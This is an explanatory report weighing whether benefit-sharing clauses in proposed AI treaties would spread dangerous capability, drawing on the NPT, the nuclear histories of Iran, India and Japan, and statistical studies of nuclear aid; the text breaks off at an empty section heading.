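# Would benefit-sharing clauses in AI agreements spread dangerous capability?

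## What benefit-sharing clauses promise and the case against them

A benefit-sharing clause is a treaty provision that promises states access to a technology's benefits if they join the treaty and keep its rules. The best-known example is in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, which promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounce nuclear weapons. Several proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) borrow this idea by offering states that accept limits on the most advanced AI a share of AI's benefits for their economies and public services. Critics point out that civilian nuclear help brought some countries closer to a bomb, and argue that help with AI might likewise bring some countries closer to AI that can cause mass harm.

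Every such clause involves a supplier (the state or firm that provides the benefit) and a recipient (the state that gets it). Much of the dispute is about what the supplier gives the recipient, so it helps to know what an AI system consists of.

### How AI models are made and used

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in files. Developers train the model with software that repeatedly runs text, images or other data through it and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve the output. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the number of weights in such models at hundreds of billions to trillions. Nobody can tell with any confidence how a model will behave by examining its weights.

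After training, people give the model a question or a task, and the computers that hold its weights calculate a response, a step called inference. Training and inference both need compute, or processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The chips are hard to make, and single companies control some steps of their production, as the Dutch firm ASML does for lithography machines. Most of the firms that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are in the United States and China.

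Users can access a model in two ways. Under hosted access, the model runs on the supplier's machines, and users send requests through an application or a programming interface (API). The supplier keeps the weights and can monitor, limit or end the service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model without permission and alter it by further training, and the supplier cannot recall the copies. Suppliers of compute have a similar choice. They can rent out processing power from their own data centres and later withdraw it, or ship the chips and give up most of that control.

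### What counts as benefit sharing

Dennis and colleagues define AI benefit sharing as deliberate efforts to widen or speed up other countries' access to AI's potential economic and wider social benefits. This definition covers both cash payments and chip shipments, which carry very different risks, so the GovAI report groups the options by what is transferred.

- Development resources are the inputs for building and adapting models: compute, technical talent, data, and information about training methods. States could pool compute as European governments pool money for particle physics at CERN, or pay for training centres like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supports for nuclear energy.
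- Access to finished systems can come through subsidies, lower prices in poor countries, or open-weight release. Price matters more than it may seem to a reader in a rich country. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which over a year came to at least a fifth of average income per head in low-income countries.
- Financial proceeds are a share of the money AI earns. Governments could tax AI profits and spend the revenue on aid, or companies could commit in advance to give away profits above a very high threshold, an idea known as the Windfall Clause.

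Some proposals mix these forms. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper that draws on an expert workshop, recommends a public infrastructure of datasets, models and APIs, patterned on India's digital payment system.

The GovAI classification gives three motives for benefit sharing, which support different kinds of sharing. The first is faster growth and better public services in poorer countries, for which money or cheap hosted access may be enough. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop and regulate technology without undue outside control, which favours sharing chips, skills and perhaps weights. The third is geopolitical, and treaty clauses are mostly based on it. A leading state can use benefits to win partners and markets, or make access conditional on safety rules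 that others would otherwise ignore.

Part of the geopolitical motive for benefit-sharing is that it could discourage racing. A state that trusts a promise of shared gains loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to rush out unsafe systems. Dennis and colleagues also report, from formal models of AI competition, that sharing a particular technology could have the opposite effect by bringing a lagging state close enough to the leader that it enters a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Which effect is more likely depends on the form of the benefit, because training methods close a technical gap directly and money does not.

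### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear version of this exchange began on 8 December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that governments should give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would put it to use in agriculture, medicine and electricity generation. The speech became known as "Atoms for Peace", and the IAEA was founded in 1957. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author describe the programme as a grand bargain in which nations would get peaceful technology and expertise if they accepted oversight and limits on weapons work. They add that it was also Cold War strategy, meant to reinforce American technological leadership and contain Soviet influence.

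The NPT turned the bargain into mutual legal duties. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire or make them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards, which are IAEA inspections to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that a state keeps to its non-proliferation duties. Its second paragraph obliges all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information, and those able to help must cooperate in doing so, with regard for the needs of developing regions. Besides technology, states without nuclear weapons received a promise in Article VI that all parties, including the nuclear powers, would negotiate towards disarmament.

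Article IV is broad, but suppliers can tell from it what kinds of things they have agreed to exchange. Its limits are less clear, and it does not list the equipment that is too close to weapons work to share.

American civilian nuclear aid started about fifteen years before the NPT existed, and India, which received such aid, never joined the treaty. India's case is therefore evidence about nuclear assistance in general more than about Article IV. The treaty also has a respectable record on its main purpose, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues note that it has 191 parties and generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, although India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving.

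### What the AI drafts offer

The AI proposals modeled on the NPT are mostly vaguer than its Article IV. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out a complete treaty that would ban AI systems trained with more than a set amount of compute. Its Article VII, on benefits, is a single sentence in which each party undertakes to collaborate in good faith on "effective measures" so that potential benefits from "safe and beneficial" AI systems "are distributed globally". The article doesn't specify which goods or services would be shared, who would supply them or when. The treaty defines dangerous AI systems but not safe and beneficial ones. Article VII is also a weak incentive to join, because the benefits don't depend on compliance and "globally" would include states that never signed. The firmest limit on sharing is in Article II, which forbids transferring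 or possessing any system above the compute cap.

The MIRI draft, which would also ban training above a set scale, makes its promise in the preamble, where the parties seek to "preserve access to the benefits" of AI while avoiding its dangers. Scher and colleagues say they modelled this preamble on the NPT's. Article I offers permission more than aid, since it allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The commentary adds that security and access to AI infrastructure "for allowed use" could encourage reluctant states to join, but does not specify how much infrastructure or who would pay.

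Another version of the MIRI text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website of a 2025 book on superintelligence, is more precise about hardware. Sales of AI chips between parties are presumed approved, while approval for sales of chipmaking machines depends on the risk that the buyer diverts them or leaves the treaty. Sales of either to states outside the treaty are presumed denied. This is the clearest attempt in any of these drafts to grade goods by how much independence they would give a recipient. The treaty also lets members contribute voluntarily to capacity-building, including for beneficial uses of safe AI, but does not require them to do so.

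*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), a policy essay, proposes a framework with three commitments: domestic safety regulation, benefit sharing, and coordination to keep high-risk AI from non-members. States that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes for other states, partly to compensate them for the burdens of regulation. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to deployed models, help in tailoring models to local needs, dedicated inference capacity, domestic capacity-building, and cash. O'Keefe admits that "we are far from understanding" what an attractive and just arrangement would look like. He also expects difficulty persuading states to accept one, because some people in the Global South feel that programmes like the IAEA's fell short of their aspirations, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

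Oxford's *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, December 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The second and third can conflict directly, since technology transfer is meant to spread skills and equipment. The definition makes safety a condition, but a negotiator would still need a test for which transfers meet it.

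Proposals outside the NPT tradition leave similar gaps. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to underserved groups. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for "controlled cross-border flows" of compute, algorithms, data and applications. That list ranges from ordinary software to the inputs for a frontier model, so the risk depends on what "controlled" means.

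As of late 2026, no agreement in force appears to contain a clause that gives states AI benefits in return for limits on their own AI. Dennis and colleagues cite two looser commitments. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative lists shared benefits among its principles, and a 2024 American partnership pledged $100 million for capacity-building and wider access in developing countries. Security diplomacy has moved slowly. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) found that many of the international conversations of 2025 were still exploratory and focused on terminology and identifying concerns. AI clauses therefore have no track record, and both sides argue from drafts, the technology and the nuclear analogy.

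### The case against, in five premises

Some of the sharpest warnings about benefit sharing come from its supporters. O'Keefe cautions that a recipient might defect from the agreement "but still walk away with shared assets", such as compute and model weights. Dennis and colleagues write that the harms from misuse and riskier competition could entirely outweigh the benefits. They all treat these risks as a design problem. A critic who thinks the clauses themselves would spread dangerous capability, meaning the ability to cause mass harm with an AI system or to build a system that could, is making a stronger claim. The full argument for it needs five premises.

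1. Peaceful nuclear aid raised recipients' capacity to build weapons. Hatz and her co-author accept a version of this, writing that Atoms for Peace accelerated proliferation in some cases. The premise concerns capacity and not intent. A state can hold a latent capability, the materials, equipment and skills to build a weapon quickly if it decided to, for decades without deciding to; Iran's long-disputed programme is the usual example.

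2. Shared AI resources would do the same for dangerous AI. In favour, the same chips can serve a hospital or a weapons project, and Dennis and colleagues count flexibility among compute's attractions as a thing to share. Against it, they observe that the inputs depend on one another, so that chips are of limited use to a country without the engineers to exploit them. Hatz and her co-author add that AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent. A critic can take that to mean that there is no line for inspectors to guard. A defender can reply, with O'Keefe, that AI chips have a far wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

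3. Some recipients, or people inside them, would use that capacity. Nuclear weapons have so far needed a state behind them. AI widens the field of suspects, because a small group with a copied model might do serious damage without its government's knowledge. Dennis and colleagues mention help with biological weapons as one possibility, and call its likelihood contentious.

4. They would not have had it as soon otherwise. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that sharing adds to what would exist without it. Dennis and colleagues give a reason for doubt: people in more than 150 countries had already downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in all. If a capability is about to become public anyway, a treaty transfer moves its arrival by months. For capabilities that only two or three firms possess, the gap could be much longer.

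5. No form of sharing that recipients would accept avoids the problem. Money and hosted access look safer than weights or chips. But in a summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that financial transfers may do little for countries that want self-determination and a part in AI development. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, tries to separate benefit-sharing from power-sharing, and its author concedes that the distinction is fuzzy.

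The nuclear history is evidence for the claim about AI, but a critic could give it up and argue from the technology alone. The claims about AI resources, bad use and timing must all be true of the same transfer. Even if weights are dangerous, chips are scarce and some recipient is untrustworthy, the argument fails unless a clause would send that recipient goods that are both scarce and dangerous. The last premise is the easiest to refute because it is a universal claim, so a single package that is both acceptable and safe would disprove it. O'Keefe's own standard is that such a package must empower recipients and survive their defection.

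Even if all five premises hold, they show only that the clauses would spread some dangerous capability. Whether a state should refuse to sign also depends on what the agreement prevents. If a clause gives a dozen countries better access to AI and so brings them under limits they would otherwise have rejected, there could be less dangerous capability in the world than with no agreement. The critic has to compare the treaty, including its clause, with the realistic alternative, which may be a treaty that few states join.

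## Latent capability: what peaceful nuclear assistance left in Iran and India

Critics usually cite Iran and India to support their first premise, that peaceful nuclear aid raised recipients' capacity to build weapons. Foreign governments helped both countries acquire research reactors for civilian use, and both later did secret work on nuclear explosives. But aid contributed far more to India's first nuclear test than to Iran's stock of enriched uranium, which Iran produced mainly with equipment it bought on the black market or built itself.

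### Capability, intention and hedging

A country has a latent nuclear capability if it could build a weapon quickly after deciding to. The hardest part is making the explosive material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so researchers usually look for plants that can produce one or the other. Using that test, *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to build a bomb between 1939 and 2012, only 10 of which went on to acquire nuclear weapons.

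The count depends on the threshold used for latent capability. It includes countries whose only plant was a laboratory, some of which would have needed years to make enough material for a bomb. Peru and Thailand could not make the material, yet they received top scores on older measures that relied on general industry and research reactors. Participants in a 2014 workshop at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, disagreed over whether the field needed a precise definition.

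None of these measures accounts for a country's intentions. A country may enrich uranium to secure its supply of reactor fuel. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes (2026) that Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity, and that some countries are considering building their own plants to guard against supply shocks. Such plants would add to their latent capability whatever their reasons for building them.

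Other governments deliberately keep the weapons option open, a policy that specialists call hedging. Ariel Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, defines hedging as a position between pursuing a weapon and giving up the pursuit, and uses it to explain why the dozens of nuclear powers forecast in the 1960s never appeared. Outsiders struggle to recognise hedging because a hedger and a country with purely commercial aims can own identical plants. Analysts have to judge from how secretive the government is, whether its plants make economic sense, and how it treats inspectors.

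To make a finished weapon, engineers must also shape the material, surround it with precisely timed explosives and make the device small enough for an aircraft or missile to carry. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear-weapon state until it tested again in 1998.

### Two routes to bomb material, and breakout time

About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, cylinders in which the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. One centrifuge raises the share very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and a bomb normally needs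 about 90 percent.

Enrichment percentages are a poor guide to the effort involved, because most of the work comes at the low levels. Suppose operators start with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and keep all seven. They must remove about 809 of the other atoms to reach 3.67 percent, about 988 to reach 60 percent, and about 992 to reach 90 percent. Going from 60 to 90 percent therefore means removing only about four more atoms. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but by the standard engineering measure, called separative work, roughly 99 percent of the effort needed to reach 90 percent also comes before 60 percent.

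The plutonium route starts in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Operators then reprocess the used fuel, which means dissolving it in acid and separating the plutonium chemically. They work behind thick shielding because the fuel is intensely radioactive. Reprocessing can take place in a large plant or, for small amounts, in shielded chambers called hot cells. Reactors that run on natural uranium and heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) suit this route well because they need no enriched fuel and produce good weapons plutonium if operators remove the fuel early.

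Breakout time is how long a state would take to make enough material for one bomb after deciding to do so. For uranium, it is roughly *W* ÷ *C*, where *W* is the separative work remaining and *C* is the separative work the state's centrifuges can do in a week. A state can therefore shorten its breakout time by installing more centrifuges or by accumulating partly enriched uranium. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep breakout time at about a year. In July 2024, Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, put it at one or two weeks. Neither figure includes the time needed to turn the material into a working weapon, which could take many months.

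### How Iran got its programme

The United States gave Iran nuclear assistance from 1957, when the two governments signed a cooperation agreement, until the Iranian revolution of 1979. According to the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the United States exported the Tehran Research Reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells. It wanted to strengthen its alliance with the Shah and to influence Iran's policy on oil prices. Iran joined the NPT as a founding party in 1970.

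Western firms then sold Iran nuclear power technology. In the 1970s a West German company began to build a large plant at Bushehr on the Gulf coast. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* recounts how the revolution stopped the work and Iraq bombed the unfinished plant several times from 1984. By then the United States had become Iran's adversary and was pressing other suppliers to stay away, but several still helped Iran. Argentina supplied new fuel for the Tehran reactor. China provided small research reactors, uranium and plans for a plant at Isfahan to convert uranium into the gas that centrifuges need, but withdrew from the Isfahan project in 1997. Russia took over Bushehr in 1995 and eventually finished it. The terms give Russia control of the fuel, which it supplies and takes back after use.

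Between 1988 and 1992, Iranian scientists irradiated uranium pellets in the American-supplied reactor and secretly separated plutonium from some of them. Fuhrmann treats this as the leading example of civilian aid indirectly helping a weapons programme. The experiments certainly gave Iran practice in a sensitive technique, and its failure to declare them breached its inspection safeguards. But they produced far less than a gram of plutonium, and a bomb takes several kilograms. The five-megawatt research reactor was also too small to supply an arsenal at any useful speed.

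Iran got much further with enrichment, using technology from smugglers. In 1987 it bought centrifuge drawings and sample parts from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment plant. In the mid-1990s the network sold it parts for about 500 machines and drawings of a more advanced model. Iranian engineers spent years making the designs work, with materials they often had to buy through front companies. They then built a large underground plant at Natanz and a smaller one inside a mountain at Fordow, and later developed faster centrifuges of their own.

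*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how Iran also worked on the weapon itself through the covert Amad Plan from the late 1990s, until an exiled opposition group exposed parts of the programme in 2002. IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits and closer inspection in return for relief from those sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran kept to its terms at first, then gradually abandoned them as American sanctions tightened.

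Sorted by origin, the main parts of the programme look like this.

| Component | Source | Contribution to a weapons capability |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran Research Reactor, its fuel and hot cells | Open aid from the United States, later fuel from Argentina | Training, and small plutonium experiments |
| Bushehr power plant | Open sales by West Germany, then Russia | Little so far, because Russia takes back the used fuel |
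| Uranium conversion plant at Isfahan | Chinese plans, Iranian construction | Gas for the centrifuges |
| First centrifuge designs and parts | Black market (the Khan network) | The basis of the enrichment programme |
| Plants at Natanz and Fordow, later centrifuges | Iran's own work, partly with smuggled materials | Uranium enriched up to 60 percent |
| Weapon design | Iran's own secret work | Knowledge of how to turn the material into a bomb |

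Open aid accounts for the first two rows and part of the third. It also helped train some of Iran's first nuclear engineers, who studied abroad under civilian programmes, and a list of equipment leaves this out. When Iran started to enrich uranium to nearly 20 percent in 2010, it said it needed fuel for the Tehran reactor. The United States, which had supplied the reactor, strongly opposed Iran having enrichment technology. If the United States had never sent the reactor, Iran could still have bought the same centrifuge drawings in 1987, but it would have had fewer people able to use them. Nobody can say how many years that would have delayed it.

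### Iran after the strikes of 2025

Before June 2025 Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to an IAEA calculation cited in Hürriyet Daily News's *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The 2015 agreement had limited enrichment to 3.67 percent. No other state without nuclear weapons has produced uranium at 60 percent, as Asharq Al-Awsat noted in *American institute spots fortified underground Iranian facility under rapid construction* (2026). The IAEA's planning figure for one weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran's stock would have been enough for about ten weapons with further enrichment. Iran has always denied that it wants a bomb.

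On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing nuclear sites the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three of them. The chronology appears in Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026), a Persian version of an IAEA report that the Iranian news site obtained. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures, but Iran declared that agreement void in November.

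A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the heavy fighting wound down in April. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA expected its inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Few inspections have taken place since. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The only inspections in the last quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

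The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. The IAEA can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, an account of the agency's 13 November report. The agency therefore could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. As Tabnak points out, this lack of evidence does not prove that Iran moved the uranium into a weapons project.

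Inspectors also do not know where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit on the 13th, the day the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in tunnels at Isfahan, but the IAEA cannot confirm this or say whether the plant contains nuclear material. In late November a Washington institute found that a fortified site was being built quickly inside a mountain between Isfahan and Natanz. The institute thought the site might be for missiles or another military purpose and could not rule out a nuclear one.

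As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a settlement. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the IAEA could not demand access while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

Outsiders can no longer calculate Iran's breakout time. If the 60 percent uranium survived and Iran can reach it, *W* is very small, and even a modest hidden cascade could enrich it to weapons grade in weeks. If the uranium lies under rubble, or if Iran has no working centrifuges, breakout could take much longer. Bombing destroyed buildings and machines, but most of the engineers who know how to replace them remain. Bushehr, the one plant open to inspectors, is the clearest product of open foreign supply, while the missing uranium came from the enrichment programme that Iran started in secret.

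### India's reactor and its promise

India's case is more damaging to the argument for nuclear aid. In the mid-1950s Canada offered India a 40-megawatt research reactor as development assistance. The United States supplied the heavy water, and the reactor was called CIRUS, for Canada, India and the United States. It started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Mumbai. It ran on natural uranium, so India could make the fuel itself, and it was large enough to produce plutonium for a bomb or two each year.

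Canada required India to pledge that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The United States obtained a similar promise for the heavy water. Neither arrangement gave international inspectors a right to verify compliance, and the IAEA did not yet exist when Canada and India signed their agreement in 1956. India then built its own reprocessing plant beside the reactor, and the plant was running by the mid-1960s. It used a chemical method that the United States had declassified, and an American engineering firm helped with the early design.

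In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wrote to warn Indira Gandhi that Canada would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied material for an explosion. Gandhi declined to discuss the possibility, which she called hypothetical. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor.

India maintained that it had kept its word because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The phrase sounded less absurd then than it does now, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both run programmes to dig canals and reach oil and gas with nuclear charges. The Canadian agreement also did not define "peaceful". The NPT closed this loophole for its members by banning "other nuclear explosive devices" along with weapons, but India had refused to join. Canada rejected India's interpretation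 and ended nuclear cooperation, but India kept the CIRUS reactor, which continued to produce plutonium until 2010.

The reactor and heavy water were essential, and both came openly as aid from suppliers who believed they were supporting civilian science. India built the reprocessing plant with some foreign help and designed the device itself. It had no equivalent of the Khan network and did not have to hide the equipment.

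The test also changed the rules for later recipients. Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, describes in the magazine Asterisk how supplier countries listed exports that would require inspection safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country would now find it very hard to get a reactor on the 1956 terms. India's experience shows what can happen when a supplier gives away a plutonium-producing reactor on trust, but it is weaker evidence about aid under modern safeguards.

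### Japan, with the capability and no bomb

Few countries received more civilian nuclear help than Japan. American companies supplied most of its early power reactors, Britain supplied its first commercial one, and a French firm designed its first reprocessing plant, which opened at Tokai in 1977. Japan later added an enrichment plant. It owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. The plutonium held in Japan would be enough for many hundreds of weapons.

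According to Robichaud's Asterisk essay, American defence officials in 1963 expected eight more states to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. Four of them built nuclear explosives (China, India, Israel and South Africa, which later dismantled its own), but Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany did not. The British politician Denis Healey had written in 1960 that no country had yet resisted making the bomb once it had the physical ability, but that pattern did not hold in the following decades.

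Japan's case supports the critics' first premise as strongly as India's does, because foreign assistance plainly helped give Japan the means to make bomb material. But Japan has not decided to make a bomb. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) argues that everyone understands that Japan, Germany and the Netherlands could build one quickly, while few if any foreign observers think they are trying. He believes that being in this position can give a country some leverage over its adversaries without building a bomb.

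Plausible reasons for Japan's restraint include its American security guarantee, a public that remembers Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and close IAEA inspection of its plants. Levite attributes restraint in general mostly to the political climate that the United States created, and warns that some states could change course if circumstances changed. It is impossible to tell from one country which of these reasons mattered most, or whether Japan would still abstain without its alliance.

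Iran's history is a reason to worry about that uncertainty. The United States supplied the Tehran reactor to a friendly monarchy, but twelve years after the reactor started up, a hostile government owned it. A supplier can assess the current government's intentions, but the equipment and trained people may still be there under the next one.

### How far the cases support the first premise

The premise is true in its modest form. Peaceful aid raised the capacity to build weapons in at least some countries, and in India it provided the reactor that made the plutonium for the first test. A defender of benefit sharing who denies this is wrong on the facts. A fair claim about Iran is much narrower, which is that American aid left behind a small reactor, some useful equipment and a group of people who knew the field. Attributing Iran's enriched uranium to Atoms for Peace leaves out Khan and three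 decades of Iranian engineering.

It is harder to tell how much sooner aid brought either country to a capability. India already had able physicists and a government that wanted nuclear independence. It later built a larger reactor of the same general type, Dhruva, which started up in 1985, 25 years after CIRUS. That gap may overstate the time CIRUS saved, because without the Canadian reactor India might have started on its own much earlier. But India's engineers had also learned from CIRUS when they designed Dhruva, so the time saved may have been longer than 25 years. The historical record can't show what India would have done without the help.

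The choice of cases is also a problem. People remember CIRUS because it made the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, while few people write about research reactors that spent forty years making medical isotopes. Even a complete list of recipients that built bombs would not show that aid made bombs more likely, since governments that already wanted a bomb had an extra reason to ask for reactors. To separate those explanations, researchers have to compare many recipients with similar countries that got little or no help.

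## Whether nuclear assistance made weapons programmes more likely

To test whether nuclear aid made weapons programmes more likely, political scientists have compared recipients with other countries over half a century. For each country in each year, such as Brazil in 1975, they record the aid it had received by then and whether it started a weapons programme or acquired a weapon. Both outcomes depend on a government's choices as well as its means, so the studies bear on two of the critics' premises, that aid raised capacity and that some recipients would use that capacity to pursue weapons.

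The results conflict, largely because researchers counted different things as aid, from a training agreement to a bomb design.

### Civilian agreements of every kind

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) makes the broadest claim, that countries receiving peaceful nuclear aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a weapon. It tests this using more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000.

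In his doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann argues that civilian aid creates a nuclear bureaucracy and a body of trained scientists, which make a government more willing to consider a bomb. The same skills and technology later make it easier to finish one. Governments need not plan this at the start, and often import equipment for civilian purposes before changing their minds.

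In the 2009 study, the link between nuclear assistance and weapons programmes was especially strong for countries that also faced security threats. A threatened country already has a motive to build a bomb, and aid makes it easier to act on, whereas a secure country may employ nuclear physicists for decades without wanting one. If so, an average over all recipients overstates the danger of helping secure countries and understates it for threatened ones.

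Fuhrmann's finding also covers aid that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist and that the main suppliers should reconsider how willingly they give aid.

However, a signed agreement is an imperfect measure of aid. *Atomic Assistance* (Fuhrmann, 2012) separated the agreements by type and found that those on nuclear energy were also associated with a higher chance of pursuing weapons. But *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) points out that more than twenty countries in the data signed agreements on nuclear power and never began to build a power reactor. Some of those countries may have received training or smaller equipment, and others very little. Signing many agreements could also reflect a government's strong desire for nuclear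 technology, for reasons the data do not record.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) covers a different channel, the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which sends experts and equipment to member states and trains their staff. This programme is the closest nuclear precedent for an AI clause that an international body would carry out. According to Miller, Brown and Kaplow found more proliferation among countries that got IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. The programme also supports cancer treatment and crop breeding, but their result is not evidence that those kinds of help lead to weapons.

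### Enrichment, reprocessing and bomb designs

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, examined a much narrower category that he calls sensitive nuclear assistance: help designing or building a weapon, large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He left out reactors, scientific exchanges and fuel services. He found 12 recipients between 1945 and 2000: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea.

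Aid of this kind removes several obstacles. A proven design lets engineers skip years of failed attempts. Iraq, working largely alone, tried at least four enrichment methods between 1981 and 1991 before settling on a fifth. By contrast, when China supplied Pakistan with enrichment technology in the early 1980s, Chinese technicians stayed until the plant was fully working. Imports can also save money, and they leave other governments less time to object. France began sensitive aid to Israel in 1959, and Israel had assembled its first weapon by 1967.

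Kroenig compared countries that received sensitive nuclear aid with those that did not, adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. The aid raised the risk of acquiring a weapon by 711 percent, to about eight times what it was without aid. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, it raised the risk by 338 percent.

Both figures are very uncertain. The standard error of the first implies a 95 percent range from a little over twice the risk to about 28 times. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive aid. The result holds if any one of those three is left out, but loses statistical significance if any two are. Kroenig calls this unsurprising, because only one aided country that acquired weapons would then remain, but it also means that his finding depends on three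 countries.

Those three countries had unusual suppliers. France gave Israel a weapon design as well as a reactor and a reprocessing plant. China gave Pakistan a weapon design and highly enriched uranium, and the Soviet Union helped China partly to strengthen it against an American attack. These governments were arming a partner, and a clause on peaceful benefits would promise nothing similar. The same list of recipients includes Japan and Brazil, which have large civilian nuclear industries and no bomb. The 711 percent figure is therefore an average over very different transfers, and a poor guide to the danger of an enrichment plant sold openly for civilian use.

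Kroenig's cases also don't fit his argument neatly. He says Egypt failed because suppliers turned it down, but his own list includes French help with reprocessing in 1980.

When Kroenig tested reactors separately, he found that countries that had received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. He suggests that the NPT's bargain may be working, which is close to the opposite of Fuhrmann's conclusion. The following year, Christoph Bluth, Rensselaer Lee, William Sailor and Kroenig responded in print to *Spreading Temptation*, and Fuhrmann answered them (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*).

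Kroenig and Fuhrmann disagree partly because they measure different things. Kroenig's reactor variable records only whether a country had ever received help building a reactor, while Fuhrmann's data cover agreements of every kind, including many that did not involve a reactor. Kroenig's definition of sensitive aid also excludes reactors such as the Canadian-supplied CIRUS, so his data count India as having built a bomb without sensitive aid. India, the critics' best case, therefore supports a broad suspicion of civilian aid but not the claim that only enrichment and reprocessing matter.

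### Relative and absolute risk

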